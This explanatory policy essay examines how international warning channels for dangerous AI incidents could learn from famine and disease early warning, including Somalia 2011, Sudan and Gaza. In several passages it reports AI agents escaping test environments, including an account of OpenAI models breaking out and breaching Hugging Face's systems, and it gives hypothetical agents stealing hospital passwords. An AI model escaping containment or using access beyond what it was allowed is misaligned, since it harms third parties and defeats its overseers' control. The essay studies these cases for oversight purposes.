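# Designing international warning channels for dangerous AI incidents and capabilities

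## What a warning channel has to do

A warning channel is an agreed route, with named senders and receivers, for passing news of a danger across borders. Even accurate, early news can fail to prevent harm. In the eleven months before the United Nations declared famine in Somalia in July 2011, two monitoring bodies issued 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings to aid agencies and donors, but funding stayed flat until the declaration. *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012), a study for the think tank Chatham House, reports that tens of thousands of people had probably died by then.

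Warning channels exist for hunger, disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set one up for incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI). Unlike a newspaper story or a researcher's worried post, a channel rests on prior agreement. One party has promised to send warnings, another has promised to receive them, and ideally both know what happens next.

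### The six steps

Any warning passes through six steps. For example, when a new fever appears in a rural district, a nurse notices several patients with the same odd symptoms. The district office reports the cases to the health ministry. A laboratory verifies the report by checking it against evidence that the sender does not control. A committee judges how serious the disease is and how far it might spread. The ministry or the World Health Organization (WHO) sends out an alert. Hospitals and border posts in neighbouring countries then act on it.

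Chatham House's *How to bolster food security through global early-warning systems* (2025) divides the sequence differently, into risk knowledge, detection and forecasting, communication, response, and financing. Including financing is useful because receivers cannot act on an alert without money. The scheme has no separate heading for verification or judgement, which are likely to be hard steps for AI because most of the evidence sits on a company's own computers.

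The steps happen one after another, so a delay in one delays all the later ones. In an invented example, a developer's newest model becomes able on day 0 to hijack the control software of a common make of water pump. On day 30, another company will release an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run) with the same skill, and attacks will begin that day. Water utilities need 14 days to install a fix. Two possible warning channels differ only in how long the developer takes to give outside checkers what they need, which is three days in the fast channel and three weeks in the slow one.

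| Step | Prompt channel finishes on | Slow channel finishes on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer detects the skill | day 2 | day 2 |
| Developer reports it | day 3 | day 3 |
| Outside checkers verify it | day 6 | day 24 |
| An expert body judges how serious it is | day 8 | day 26 |
| The alert goes out | day 9 | day 27 |
| Utilities finish installing the fix | day 23 | day 41 |

In the prompt channel, the utilities have 21 days between the alert and the attacks, and they finish the fix a week early. In the slow channel, they have three days and finish eleven days after the attacks begin. Nobody in the slow channel gets a fact wrong, and five of its six steps take exactly as long as in the prompt one. Even if the two steps after the delay, judging and alerting, took no time, the fix would still come on day 38, which is too late.

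Health agencies have measured the same effect in real outbreaks. Their 7-1-7 target asks a country to detect an outbreak within seven days, notify the authorities within one day and complete its early response within seven more. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* reports results for 1,435 events that Thailand assessed between January 2024 and June 2025. Officials detected 85% of events on time, notified the authorities of 73% on time and responded to 83% on time, but only 50% of events met all three targets. That is close to the 52% expected if delays at each step were independent (0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83 ≈ 0.52). On the same assumption, a channel of six steps, each on time 85% of the time, would deliver only about 38% of its warnings without a delay.

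The slowest step seems to vary. In Thailand it was notification, but in a review of 41 events cited in the 7-1-7 Alliance's *Frequently Asked Questions*, 71% met the target for notification, 54% for detection and 49% for response. Medians can also hide missed targets. Five countries had respectable medians of six days to detect, none to notify and eight to respond, yet according to *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* only a minority of their events met every target. In Uganda's 2022 outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, the slowest step was detection. According to IANPHI (2023), the international association of national public health institutes, the virus emerged on 5 August, and health workers detected it on 17 September, reported it the same day, and completed the early response on 26 September. Detection took 43 of the 52 days, a delay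 that same-day notification could not make up for.

### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident | An event in which an AI system causes harm or escapes the limits that people set for it | An AI agent breaks out of a test environment and damages another company's servers |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused serious harm but did not | An agent obtains a hospital's passwords, and an engineer disconnects it before it uses them |
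| Capability alert | A warning that a model can do something dangerous, sent before anyone has come to harm | A developer tells governments that its unreleased model can break into power-grid software |
| Trigger | The condition that obliges someone to send an alert or to act on one | A single case of smallpox obliges a state to notify the WHO |
| Notification | A confidential report to a government or international body | A ministry tells the WHO about a cluster of pneumonia cases, and the press hears nothing |
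| Public alert | A warning that anyone can read | The WHO publishes advice for travellers to the affected region |
| False alarm | An alert about a danger that does not materialise | Agencies buy food ahead of a drought, and the rains come |
| Missed alarm | A danger that arrives with no alert, or with one too late to use | The slow channel's alert on day 27 in the water-pump case |
| Lead time | The time between an alert and the harm it warns of | An alert on day 9 and an attack on day 30 leave 21 days |

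A false alarm is not necessarily a mistake, because a minor precaution against a serious danger can be worth taking even when the danger usually does not occur.

Definitions differ on whether an escape from a test environment counts as an incident if it harms nobody. Perset and Aranda (2024), in the OECD report *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, use "incident" only for events that lead to actual harm. They class near misses as "AI hazards", meaning events that could plausibly lead to an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a wider definition that includes events in which AI systems "nearly cause" harm. A law that required companies to report "incidents" in the OECD's sense would not cover near misses or capability alerts.

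The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends that companies, researchers and governments share most near misses and precursor events with one another voluntarily, and that reporting be mandatory only for events above a defined threshold. It argues that broad duties produce so many reports that officials lose sight of the urgent ones, and that companies share less freely if sharing can trigger a legal obligation. The Forum's members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, would have to do the reporting, so its argument calls for some caution. Still, the concern about volume is real. Bailey found that aid agencies were raising famine warnings by email with managers who might receive a hundred messages a day.

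In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria for deciding when an AI event needs international attention and applied them to ten cases. Five cases qualified for international coordination, two qualified for a lesser alert, and three did not qualify for either. One of the lesser alerts was for an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. The exposure had done little harm, and only the near-miss criterion captured how bad it could have been. One of the three excluded cases was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, even though the researchers themselves class it as a near miss. Because the researchers chose and graded the ten cases themselves, the results cannot show how often such criteria fail, but they do show where the criteria can fail.

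The researchers therefore argue for a short list of events, such as the theft of a model's files, that should trigger an alert before anyone confirms harm. They would reserve these alerts for cases where the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. Capability alerts fit these criteria well. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, sketches a system for them, but only for American companies reporting to the American government.

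### Why a correct warning can change nothing

Researchers on conflict prevention call the trouble in Somalia the warning-response gap. George and Holl observed in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997) that specialists disagree about the scope of prevention but agree that it has no chance without early warning. Early warning is far from enough, though. Monnier, Benett and colleagues argue in *Warning Without Response* that even robust conflict-warning systems rarely prompt timely political action. Officials ask for more data and more certainty, and violence has often begun by the time they have them.

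Intelligence agencies have the same complaint. The National Intelligence University (2024), which educates American intelligence officers, treats warning as communication meant to prompt and enable an informed response. By that standard, an accurate report is incomplete as a warning if it doesn't help its reader respond. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* lists sound warnings that changed no decision, including the American president's briefing of 6 August 2001 and the signs of Hamas's intentions before 7 October 2023. Such lists make the people who warn look more reliable than they are, because ignored warnings that came true are remembered far more often than those that did not.

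Bailey, drawing on interviews with 30 donor, agency and early-warning staff, gives the best account of why receivers wait. Acting early puts a particular official at immediate risk. If the crisis never appears, that official has wasted taxpayers' funds and anyone can trace the decision, whereas an official who waits shares the blame with every other donor. Success earns little credit, because proving that early money prevented a famine means showing what would have happened without it. One agency worker told Bailey that asking donors for early funds amounted to asking them to risk their jobs. Television pictures can reverse these incentives within hours. Another interviewee remembered a call from a minister's office with instructions to find something to spend 10 million on by that afternoon.

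In *Is Prevention the Answer?*, Call and Campbell (2018) describe a similar difficulty with armed conflict. Leaders struggle to persuade voters that rising violence in a distant country deserves their money. Monnier and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that each dollar spent on preventing conflict returns between $26 and $75 in countries that have not yet had a conflict, but they find that donors still treat prevention as a cost. On this view the remedy has to be political. In the summary of a later Chatham House project by GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, governments must expect some reward for reducing famine risk and some penalty for failing to.

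Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, think the literature overstates lack of will as a problem and pays too little attention to the quality of the warnings. They argue that signs and indications are not yet warnings. If the main problem is will, a channel needs commitments that receivers make in advance, preferably with money tied to a trigger, whereas if it is quality, the channel needs clearer warnings. The Somalia case gives some support to both views. The bulletins were plain and grew more urgent, which is hard to reconcile with a failure of communication. Yet one donor told Bailey that a February warning of a possible severe crisis was no use for unlocking funds. Donors responded to figures for deaths and malnutrition, which the forecasts tended to leave out.

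Other receivers are willing to act but cannot. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an office may have a mechanism for receiving reports about AI but lack the staff and procedures to act on them.

### Who sees an AI danger first

An AI developer is usually the first to see what its model can do, because the model runs on the developer's own machines, often before the public knows it exists. The developer also has the most to lose if the news gets out. By contrast, many people can see a drought coming from rain gauges, satellite images and market prices, which are open to anyone, so analysts don't have to rely on someone admitting to a problem. Outbreaks are seen in clinics by doctors and nurses, who mostly had no part in causing them.

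The breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, shows how knowledge of a danger can be divided among several parties. OpenAI noticed models escaping their test environment in late May 2026 but let the evaluation continue (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) likewise describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know which model was behind the attack. The following week OpenAI said the model was one of its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Outside evaluators came last, with an investigation that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, published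 in August (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). In Meyer and Otto's terms, OpenAI had a sign in May, but nobody turned it into a warning.

Gomez and colleagues found the same split in their cases. A developer can see its model help someone with a weapon, or see a thief take the model's files, without seeing the harm that follows, while a victim may not know the source of the harm. Government testers, such as the AI safety institutes that several countries set up after ChatGPT's release in 2022, could in principle connect the harm to its source, though what they see depends heavily on which models companies give them and when. An AI warning channel therefore needs to take reports from several kinds of sources, whereas a famine warning system can manage with a few good analysts.

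### What famine and disease can teach

Famine and disease have the longest records to learn from because warnings about them have been issued so often. According to Bailey, food crises linked to drought have killed more than half a million people since 1980, and researchers were already documenting ignored famine warnings in 1995. For disease, the 7-1-7 Alliance draws on timings for 296 outbreaks in three years, with a median of eight days to detection and three to notification. Serious nuclear accidents and serious AI incidents are too few for such statistics.

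The comparison is weakest on speed. A drought builds over a season or more, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out tens of thousands of actions in one weekend. The causes of AI incidents are also harder to establish. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, compared the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl accidents, the ozone hole and COVID-19, and found that alarms led to international agreements most readily where the cause was clear and a trusted technical body already existed. Scientists could trace Chernobyl's fallout to one reactor, but harm from an AI system might come from the model, the way a company deployed it or a malicious user. No international body yet has both the technical skill and the diplomatic standing to determine which. The newsletter presents these conditions only as a rough guide based on a few cases.

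In one respect, governments may find it easier to act on AI warnings than on famine warnings. Responding to a famine warning means spending money on people in other countries, who cannot vote the government out. A warning about a model that can attack power grids or hospitals concerns the receiving government's own territory, which gives it a stronger reason to act before the harm is visible.

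## Somalia 2011, a famine forecast months ahead

Two bodies issued the 78 bulletins on Somalia. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) monitors hunger in many countries and is funded by the US government, though the funding stopped for part of 2025. The Food Security and Nutrition Analysis Unit (FSNAU), run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, covers only Somalia and was set up in 1994, just after the country's previous famine. Their forecasts were early and correct, so the delay in 2011 must have come from how others responded to them.

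### How analysts forecast a famine

Famine forecasts in Somalia start with the two rainy seasons, the Gu (April to June) and the Deyr (October to December), because farmers, herders and the towns that buy from them depend on these rains. Forecasters can sometimes tell months ahead that a season is likely to be poor, for instance during La Niña, when the Pacific cools. After the rains, analysts estimate the harvest and collect market prices, above all the "terms of trade", the amount of grain that a day's wage or a goat will buy. Survey teams visit a sample of households, measure the children for malnutrition and ask who has died in the past three months.

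*2011 famine in South Somalia*, by Nur, Busili and colleagues, who were FSNAU's nutrition analysts, shows how failed crops and lost purchasing power combined to cut food supplies. One example is Bakool, a southern region where many people live by both farming and herding. In a normal year, poor households there grew a quarter of their minimum food, bought a quarter with wages and a quarter by selling animals, and found the rest in other ways. By August 2011 the crop had shrunk by 88%, a day's wage bought 57% less sorghum and the sale of a goat bought 76% less. The first three sources now supplied about 3%, 11% and 6% of the minimum. Even if the other sources held up, a family could get only about 45% of the food it needed to survive. The FSNAU team put the figure at 40–50%.

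Analysts can do this calculation using the expected harvest and prices, which lets them warn of hunger a season ahead.

### A threshold counted in deaths

Agencies grade hunger on the five-phase scale of the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), in which Phase 5 is famine. An area is in famine only if at least 20% of the population faces an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day of starvation or of malnutrition and disease (FEWS NET, 2024).

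The third condition makes famine a late trigger. In a district of 100,000 people, it means 20 deaths a day, or about 600 a month. Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia, 2010-2012*, estimated that the daily death rate there would have been 0.5 to 0.8 per 10,000 without the emergency, so people are dying at two and a half to four times that rate before an area qualifies. Phase 4, "emergency", already involves one to two deaths per 10,000 a day (USAID, *IPC Explainer Graphic*, 2022). Some families may be starving well before the declaration, because households can be in Phase 5 while their area is not. This happens when too few others are as badly off, or when malnutrition and deaths have yet to reach the thresholds (IPC, 2025).

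Measurement adds a further delay. Survey teams ask about deaths over the previous three months, so when deaths are climbing, the rate they calculate lags behind the current one. In July 2011, surveyors in the farming region of Bay found malnutrition above the 30% line but a death rate of 1.10, too low for Bay to qualify as a famine. In August they found a rate of 2.17, and FSNAU and FEWS NET reported famine there on 5 September.

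An AI channel that waited for confirmed harm would have the same flaw.

### Eleven months of alerts

Nur and colleagues list the alerts that the two bodies issued before the declaration. The main ones were these:

| Date | What the forecasters reported | Time before the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | La Niña could badly reduce the harvest due in February | 11 months |
| 2 November 2010 | Early support for livelihoods could soften the effects | 8½ months |
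| 16 December 2010 | A severe crisis would persist across much of the south | 7 months |
| 26 January 2011 | Crops had failed, and people and livestock were short of water | 6 months |
| 15 March 2011 | The crisis would probably worsen, because forecasts for the next rains were poor | 4 months |
| April 2011 | Malnutrition in the south was "very critical" | 3 months |
| 6 May 2011 | The April rains had been poor | 2½ months |
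| 20 June 2011 | Food prices had reached a record | 1 month |
| 20 July 2011 | The UN declared famine in two areas | |

A cautious official would find the 15 March alert the hardest to explain away. According to ENN, a network for nutrition workers, FEWS NET warned that even average rains would leave food critically short until May or June, and that in the worst case parts of southern Somalia could see "localised famine conditions". Donors still had four months to act.

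Agencies kept their joint appeal for Somalia at about the same size, and donors gave less than in recent years. Bailey found that the appeal had raised $309 million by 20 July, when the UN declared famine, or about $44 million a month. By 20 August it had raised $625 million, so donors gave more in the month after the declaration than in the seven months before it.

Checchi and Robinson estimate that the emergency caused 258,000 excess deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, including about 133,000 among children under five. In Lower Shabelle, the worst-hit region, it killed 9% of the population and nearly 18% of young children.

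Somalia had no register of deaths, so Checchi and Robinson pooled 205 mortality surveys from across the country. They used these to build a statistical model that predicted death rates from grain prices, conflict, epidemics and the presence of food aid, and applied it to the places and months that no survey covered. They then subtracted the deaths expected without the emergency, and the result depends heavily on how that baseline is set. Two other ways of setting it gave about 164,000 and 196,000 deaths, and the full uncertainty range is 143,000 to 273,000. Checchi and Robinson prefer the method that gave the highest of the three estimates because it estimates what would have happened if food had stayed affordable and hunger had set off no epidemics.

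According to Devex's *Are slow famine declarations costing lives?*, about half of the victims had died by the time of the declaration. That would be close to 130,000 people, well above Bailey's 2012 figure of "tens of thousands". The share is less certain than the total because few surveys cover the months before May 2011, so the model has to estimate deaths for most of them. On all three baselines, though, deaths were above normal by December 2010, seven months before the declaration.

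### Why donors waited

Poor forecasting is the least convincing explanation for the late response. In FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012), Hillbruner and Moloney, who worked for FEWS NET and FSNAU, argue that the warnings stood out for their timeliness, quantity and quality. They conclude that preventable emergencies will continue as long as nobody has an incentive to act early. They were judging their own work, but Seal and Bailey, who were outside both organisations, assess the warnings the same way in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (2013).

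Donor caution played a part. Bailey (2013), in *Managing Famine Risk*, argues that delay is often a rational political strategy for a donor government. It may expect another donor to pay, fear that hostile groups will seize the aid, or not want to help a country that does not support its foreign policy. Donors and agencies also did too little after accurate warnings in Kenya and Ethiopia, which were hit by the same drought, but only Somalia had a famine. This suggests that there was another cause in the south of the country.

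Al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group that the United States had designated a terrorist organisation, controlled the worst-hit areas. Under American law, aid workers whose supplies reached the group risked up to 15 years in prison. Funding for southern and central Somalia fell by half between 2008 and 2011, mainly because the United States withdrew. According to Seal and Bailey, agencies then judged it politically unrealistic to ask for more, which helps explain why the appeal, like the donations, stayed flat.

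Al-Shabaab also restricted aid agencies' access. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's main food aid agency, left the south in January 2010 after attacks on its staff and reports that armed groups were taking its food. Al-Shabaab then banned it from returning. The other agencies made no plan to cover its absence, even though WFP formally remained the provider of last resort. But lack of access explains less than it seems to. Al-Shabaab banned 16 more agencies only in November 2011, four months after famine was declared. Médecins Sans Frontières, the Red Cross and Islamic charities kept working in its territory throughout, with some restrictions. Donors could have sent more aid through them, although probably not enough to replace WFP.

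Some agency staff were also waiting for certainty. Bailey found that many staff in Kenya had hoped the next rains would improve matters, and that staff at one agency held back because they wrongly believed an emergency response would put them over budget.

Two things changed in July 2011. The declaration of famine brought news coverage, and a licence from the US Treasury eased counter-terrorism restrictions. Al-Shabaab still held the south, the drought had not broken, and donors had known the forecasts for months. The licence had taken months to negotiate and arrived at about the same time as the declaration somewhat by coincidence, according to *Do Famine Declarations Really Lead to Increased Funding?*, a study from Tufts University's Feinstein International Center. Nobody can say how much of the funding that followed to credit to each. Either way, donors had been holding back because early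 aid carried political and legal risks for them, and more data would not have removed those risks.

Checchi and Robinson's model gives some reason to think earlier aid would have saved many people, though they did not set out to answer that question. Death rates were highest where a day's wage bought very little grain and WFP was absent, and the two together were associated with a larger increase in deaths than the sum of their separate effects. This is a correlation across surveys, so it cannot prove that food aid would have kept people alive.

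### Earlier money in 2017 and 2022

After the rains failed again in 2016, analysts in January 2017 projected a famine, and donors responded to the projection. A review of spending by DFID, then Britain's aid ministry, found that the ministry provided £170 million that year and that its early funding encouraged other donors. Somalia never crossed the famine thresholds. ODI, a British think tank, still judged the response late, because agencies should have adapted their programmes at scale during 2016, but found it much better organised than in 2011.

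The Feinstein International Center compared the money that donors committed or paid in the four months before each famine alert with the four months that began with it. Its figures for Somalia cover four alerts:

| Alert | Four months before | Four months from the alert |
|---|---|---|
| July 2011, famine declared | $94 million | $1,028 million |
| January 2017, famine projected | $202 million | $570 million |
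| April 2022, risk of famine | $366 million | $1,107 million |
| August 2022, famine projected | $1,107 million | $431 million |

A famine projection means that famine is the most likely outcome three or four months ahead, while a "risk of famine" means that famine is plausible but not the most likely outcome. In 2022 the big increase in funding followed a "risk of famine" warning, which is why the August figure shows a fall. Most of the increase was American money, and officials had based the decision to provide it partly on internal FEWS NET messages going back to late 2021. The confidential warning seems to have had an effect before the public alert.

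Somalia is unusual, however. Funding rose after seven of the 16 alerts that the centre examined in six countries and fell after the other nine. It fell, for example, after analysts found famine likely in part of South Sudan in 2020. The comparison is crude, because it cannot show what donors would have given without the alert and it misses money that agencies moved within a country. But it undermines the common belief, drawn largely from 2011, that declaring a famine brings in more money. Donors set most of their humanitarian budgets long before an alert arrives and keep only a limited reserve for unexpected needs.

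During the 2022 drought, many aid workers called for a faster declaration. Arif Husain, WFP's chief economist, told Devex that analysts needed a method that takes hours instead of weeks. Others replied that the slow, technical process protects famine findings from politics, which matters when governments dispute them, as they later did in Sudan and Gaza. The Feinstein researchers object that a lower bar would turn every emergency into a famine-prevention emergency and make it harder to prioritize the worst cases. They would rather have donors act on projections. This seems the better remedy, since even a faster declaration could come only after people had died.

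### Money released by a trigger

In anticipatory action, donors agree before a crisis on a forecast level, a sum and a use for the money. When the forecast crosses that level, they release the money without a fresh political decision. African Risk Capacity, an initiative that Bailey recommended in 2013, applies the idea to governments. Each government can draw early funds when a rainfall index shows a drought, without waiting for a damage survey. Countries share the risk across the continent, which lowers the cost because drought seldom strikes everywhere in the same year.

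A much smaller scheme ran in Somalia before the 2017 projection. According to Concern Worldwide's *How a rapid response helped to avert famine in Somalia this year*, a group of aid agencies monitored conditions in its project areas and, in June 2016, after poor early rains, began sending $30 a month to 803 of the poorest households in the region of Gedo. In November, as the next rains appeared to be failing, it raised the payment to $50 and doubled the number of households to 1,606. The first payments went out about seven months before analysts projected a famine, and before most donors had acted. But even after the increase, the scheme cost only about $80,000 a month, far too little to avert a famine by itself. It is a useful example because it made modest payments on weak evidence and larger ones as the evidence grew.

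Bailey wanted donors to adopt the same pattern, starting with measures worth taking whether or not the crisis came and releasing larger sums at trigger points fixed beforehand. The best-known estimate of the savings comes from a study for the British government by Cabot Venton and colleagues, which Bailey cites. They modelled 20 years with a drought every five years, and compared early action with emergency relief. In Wajir, a district of Kenya, early action cost $214 million, compared with $606 million for emergency relief. In southern Ethiopia it cost $734 million, compared with $3.8 billion. These costs are modelled rather than observed.

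Triggers can also fail. One based on rainfall can miss hunger caused by war, rising prices or the departure of an agency like WFP. One based on current hunger might fire constantly, because malnutrition in much of Somalia is always above emergency levels. "The map of Somalia is painted red every year", an aid worker told Bailey. Donors may also refuse to give up the decision, as Bailey expected.

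Funding is only one of five conditions that Seal and Bailey list for a timely response. The others are an agency's presence in the area, access to the people in need, the capacity to deliver aid and legal protection for its staff. If a trigger had released funds in December 2010, agencies in al-Shabaab's territory would still have faced prosecution for spending them. The parties to such a scheme would have needed to agree in advance on legal permission as well as the amount of money.

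Even a trigger that works as designed will sometimes release money for a famine that does not come. In September 2026, IPC analysts found that displaced people around the Somali city of Baidoa were at risk of famine in a plausible worst case. By late November the risk was receding, according to IPC's *Somalia* (2026). A fund with its trigger set at "risk of famine" would have paid out in September, and a strict auditor might call that a false alarm. Yet the same people were still in Phase 4 with critical levels of malnutrition, as allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026) reports. In July, aid agencies in the country had lacked 80% of the money they had asked for, according to the Norwegian Refugee Council's *Between Drought and Flood* (2026).

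## Sudan and Gaza, famine findings that governments rejected

Donors mostly accepted the forecasts for Somalia but still delayed their response. In Sudan and Gaza, the Sudanese and Israeli governments, both at war, said the findings were wrong. Both had reason to want a different finding, because a famine finding puts pressure on whoever controls the roads and border crossings food must pass through.

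### Who decides that a famine exists

The IPC classifies hunger but does not declare famines. Governments or international agencies usually do that, using the IPC's analysis (IPC, 2024). The analysis starts in each country with a working group of officials, UN agencies and aid organisations, which a government official usually heads.

The Reuters investigation by Masri, Nelson and colleagues (2024), *An elaborate global system exists to prevent famine. It's failing*, explains the reasoning. Nicholas Haan, who devised the scale in Somalia, found that local leaders accepted hard decisions about aid more readily when they had helped gather the evidence. He also says that assuming governments will cooperate is a weakness of the system. The IPC collects no data itself, and in 2024 it relied on surveys by WFP, other aid agencies and government departments. It had 60 paid staff and a budget of $8.5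 million that year.

Possible famines go to a second body, the Famine Review Committee, a handful of specialists in food, nutrition and mortality who took no part in the country analysis. They receive the raw data in confidence and publish their conclusions. A review can start if the country group finds famine, the group cannot agree, the IPC's global office sees worrying evidence, or a partner organisation asks for one. A government therefore cannot keep a case from the committee by refusing to agree, though it can still keep surveyors out. The committee is more independent of governments than of the IPC. Its members in 2025 included Haan, and two IPC staff chaired it.

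The committee can find famine "with reasonable evidence" when the data clearly pass two of the three thresholds and analysts judge that the third has probably been passed too. It used this rule in both Sudan and Gaza.

When the IPC overrides a government, it can lose access to the country, as it did in Ethiopia. In June 2021 the IPC found more than 350,000 people in Phase 5 in a crisis centred on Tigray, where the government was at war. Officials disputed the method, and the IPC published anyway, with a note that the government had not endorsed the report. Ethiopia later expelled seven senior UN officials and blocked the IPC's access. Masri and colleagues report that the IPC had done no further analysis there by December 2024.

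### Zamzam

Zamzam is a camp for displaced people near El Fasher, in Sudan's Darfur region. By mid-2024 it held about 500,000 people, and Sudan's army had been at war with a paramilitary force, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), for 15 months. In January 2024 Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) measured the upper arms of 659 randomly chosen children there and found almost 25% acutely malnourished, above the 15% famine threshold for arm measurements. In March and April MSF screened more than 4,000 children, and one in three was malnourished.

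The head of North Darfur's health ministry said that MSF had exaggerated to raise money. Sudan's ambassador to the UN was more concerned that a famine declaration would increase pressure to open a border crossing from Chad, and that arms for the RSF would come through it. The agriculture minister raised similar objections with the IPC, whose manager replied that they fell outside a famine review. The fear of arms smuggling may well have been sincere, and it is relevant to how food should be delivered, but it isn't evidence about whether people are starving.

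The committee announced its finding of famine in August 2024, six months after MSF published its survey. Using satellite images, Reuters counted at least 1.6 new graves a day in March and at least four a day by November. ABC News' *Famine conditions in Sudan's North Darfur are likely to continue through October* reports that the camp took in at least 150,000 people that spring. Those arrivals probably explain part of the increase in new graves, but not most of it.

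On 23 December 2024, Sudan's agriculture minister suspended the country's participation in the IPC, accusing it of issuing unreliable reports that "undermine Sudan's sovereignty and dignity", according to Dabanga's *Famine declared in five areas of Sudan as govt withdraws from IPC*. The IPC published its new analysis anyway the next day, finding famine in five areas, including Zamzam, and projecting it in five more by May 2025.

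JURIST's *Sudan rejects IPC famine report backed by UN* (2024) reports Sudan's complaints that the IPC analysis was speculative, lacked field data and had not been reviewed by a government team before publication. Xinhua's *Sudan voices rejection to report on famine* (2024) adds the charge that analysts had used outdated information gathered from a distance. The charge of outdated information has some merit, because the August finding covered June and July but relied on malnutrition data from January. However, MSF's spring screening pointed to worse conditions, and newer surveys were scarce partly because of military roadblocks and official obstruction.

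Some aid followed. In June the government's ambassador had opposed the UN's use of the crossing from Chad, but the government later approved it for three months and by November had extended the approval. Little food reached Zamzam, however, and for a time that autumn MSF could not treat 5,000 malnourished children because the warring parties were blocking its supplies.

The IPC kept publishing after Sudan withdrew. In May 2026 it estimated that 19.5 million people, two in five, were in Phase 3 or worse, according to WFP's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026). An IPC alert in October reported child malnutrition rates of 38% and 30.8% in two camps in South Darfur, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). The alert was a warning of deteriorating conditions, not a new finding of famine.

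### The alert that FEWS NET withdrew

On the day that Sudan suspended its participation, FEWS NET warned that if North Gaza's food supply stayed cut off, deaths there from hunger and disease would probably pass the famine threshold between January and March 2025. The American ambassador to Israel, Jack Lew, called the warning irresponsible and its data outdated. Within three days FEWS NET withdrew it at the request of its funder, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) (Knickmeyer, 2024, *Aid groups concerned after U.S. says it pushed retraction of famine warning*).

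The technical dispute was about how many people remained in North Gaza. FEWS NET used an estimate of 65,000 to 75,000, while Lew put the number of civilians at 7,000 to 15,000, in a statement quoted by the Palestine Chronicle. The famine threshold is a rate, two deaths a day per 10,000 people, so a smaller population lowers the number of deaths without necessarily changing the finding. The threshold comes to 15 deaths a day among 75,000 people and two among 10,000, which matches FEWS NET's forecast of two to 15. A smaller population could still make famine less likely, because the few trucks that got through would provide more food per person. FEWS NET said its conclusion held even for 10,000 people, though Lew's range went as low as 7,000.

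USAID said that it had read the report before publication and asked FEWS NET to address discrepancies in the population figures, but that FEWS NET published without doing so. Israel denied restricting aid and blamed aid agencies for failing to deliver hundreds of truckloads waiting at the crossings. The UN and aid groups said fighting, looting and poor security made delivery impossible. Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, accused USAID of letting politics interfere.

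The evidence does not settle whether the forecast was right. A ceasefire covered much of the forecast period, so the condition in the alert did not hold throughout. But USAID could have published its objections and left the alert standing. FEWS NET promised to release a revised version in January, according to Al Jazeera's *Retraction of US-backed Gaza famine report draws anger, scrutiny* (2024), but the whole network went offline that month.

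### Famine in Gaza Governorate

The IPC had no working group for Gaza when the war began, so it set up a temporary one run by its own staff. It feared that Israel might target analysts who worked for aid organisations in Gaza, so those analysts joined video calls with their cameras off and used numbers instead of names. The group finished its analysis on 4 August 2025, and the committee published its conclusion on 22 August, far faster than at Zamzam. The committee found famine in Gaza Governorate, the area around Gaza City, and projected that it would spread to two more governorates by the end of September.

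The Famine Review Committee had evidence that two famine thresholds had been passed in Gaza and two in Zamzam, but not the same two. IPC's *Famine Review Committee* (2025) sets out the evidence for Gaza, and Middle East Eye's *Sudan* quotes the equivalent passage on Zamzam.

| Famine threshold | Zamzam, June–July 2024 | Gaza Governorate, July–August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of households with an extreme lack of food | Inferred | 30% of households |
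| 15% of young children malnourished, by arm measurement | Almost 25%, in January | Above 15%, and doubling about every four weeks |
| Two deaths a day per 10,000 people | Above the threshold | Inferred |

Israel's government rejected the finding and accused the IPC of halving the malnutrition threshold for Gaza from 30% to 15%, ignoring the death rate, and relying on figures from Hamas, which runs Gaza's health ministry.

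The first charge is wrong, because IPC rules set a 30% threshold for surveys that compare children's weight with their height and 15% for arm measurements. The IPC had used arm measurements in Gaza since 2023. Surveys elsewhere in the Middle East typically find 1.9 times as much malnutrition by weight and height as by arm, so 15% by arm is equivalent to roughly 28.5% by weight and height. A better criticism is that the children were not a random sample, since health workers measured those who came to clinics, vaccination campaigns and feeding programmes. The committee thinks this understated malnutrition because many of the children were receiving food supplements, but clinics also attract sick children, which could push the estimate up.

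The objection about deaths is stronger. Gaza Governorate held about 45% of the Strip's 2.1 million people, so the threshold there would be about 190 deaths a day. By mid-August the health ministry was attributing about six deaths a day to malnutrition in the whole Strip. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the threshold also includes malnourished people who die of disease, and the ministry's count misses many deaths at home. An earlier household survey had found about twice as many deaths as the ministry reported, but doubling the ministry's figure would still leave it far below the threshold, and no survey covered the crucial six weeks. The committee's conclusion on deaths was an expert judgement about what malnutrition that severe does to people without food, clean water or working hospitals. IPC rules allow such a judgement, and the committee said it was making one.

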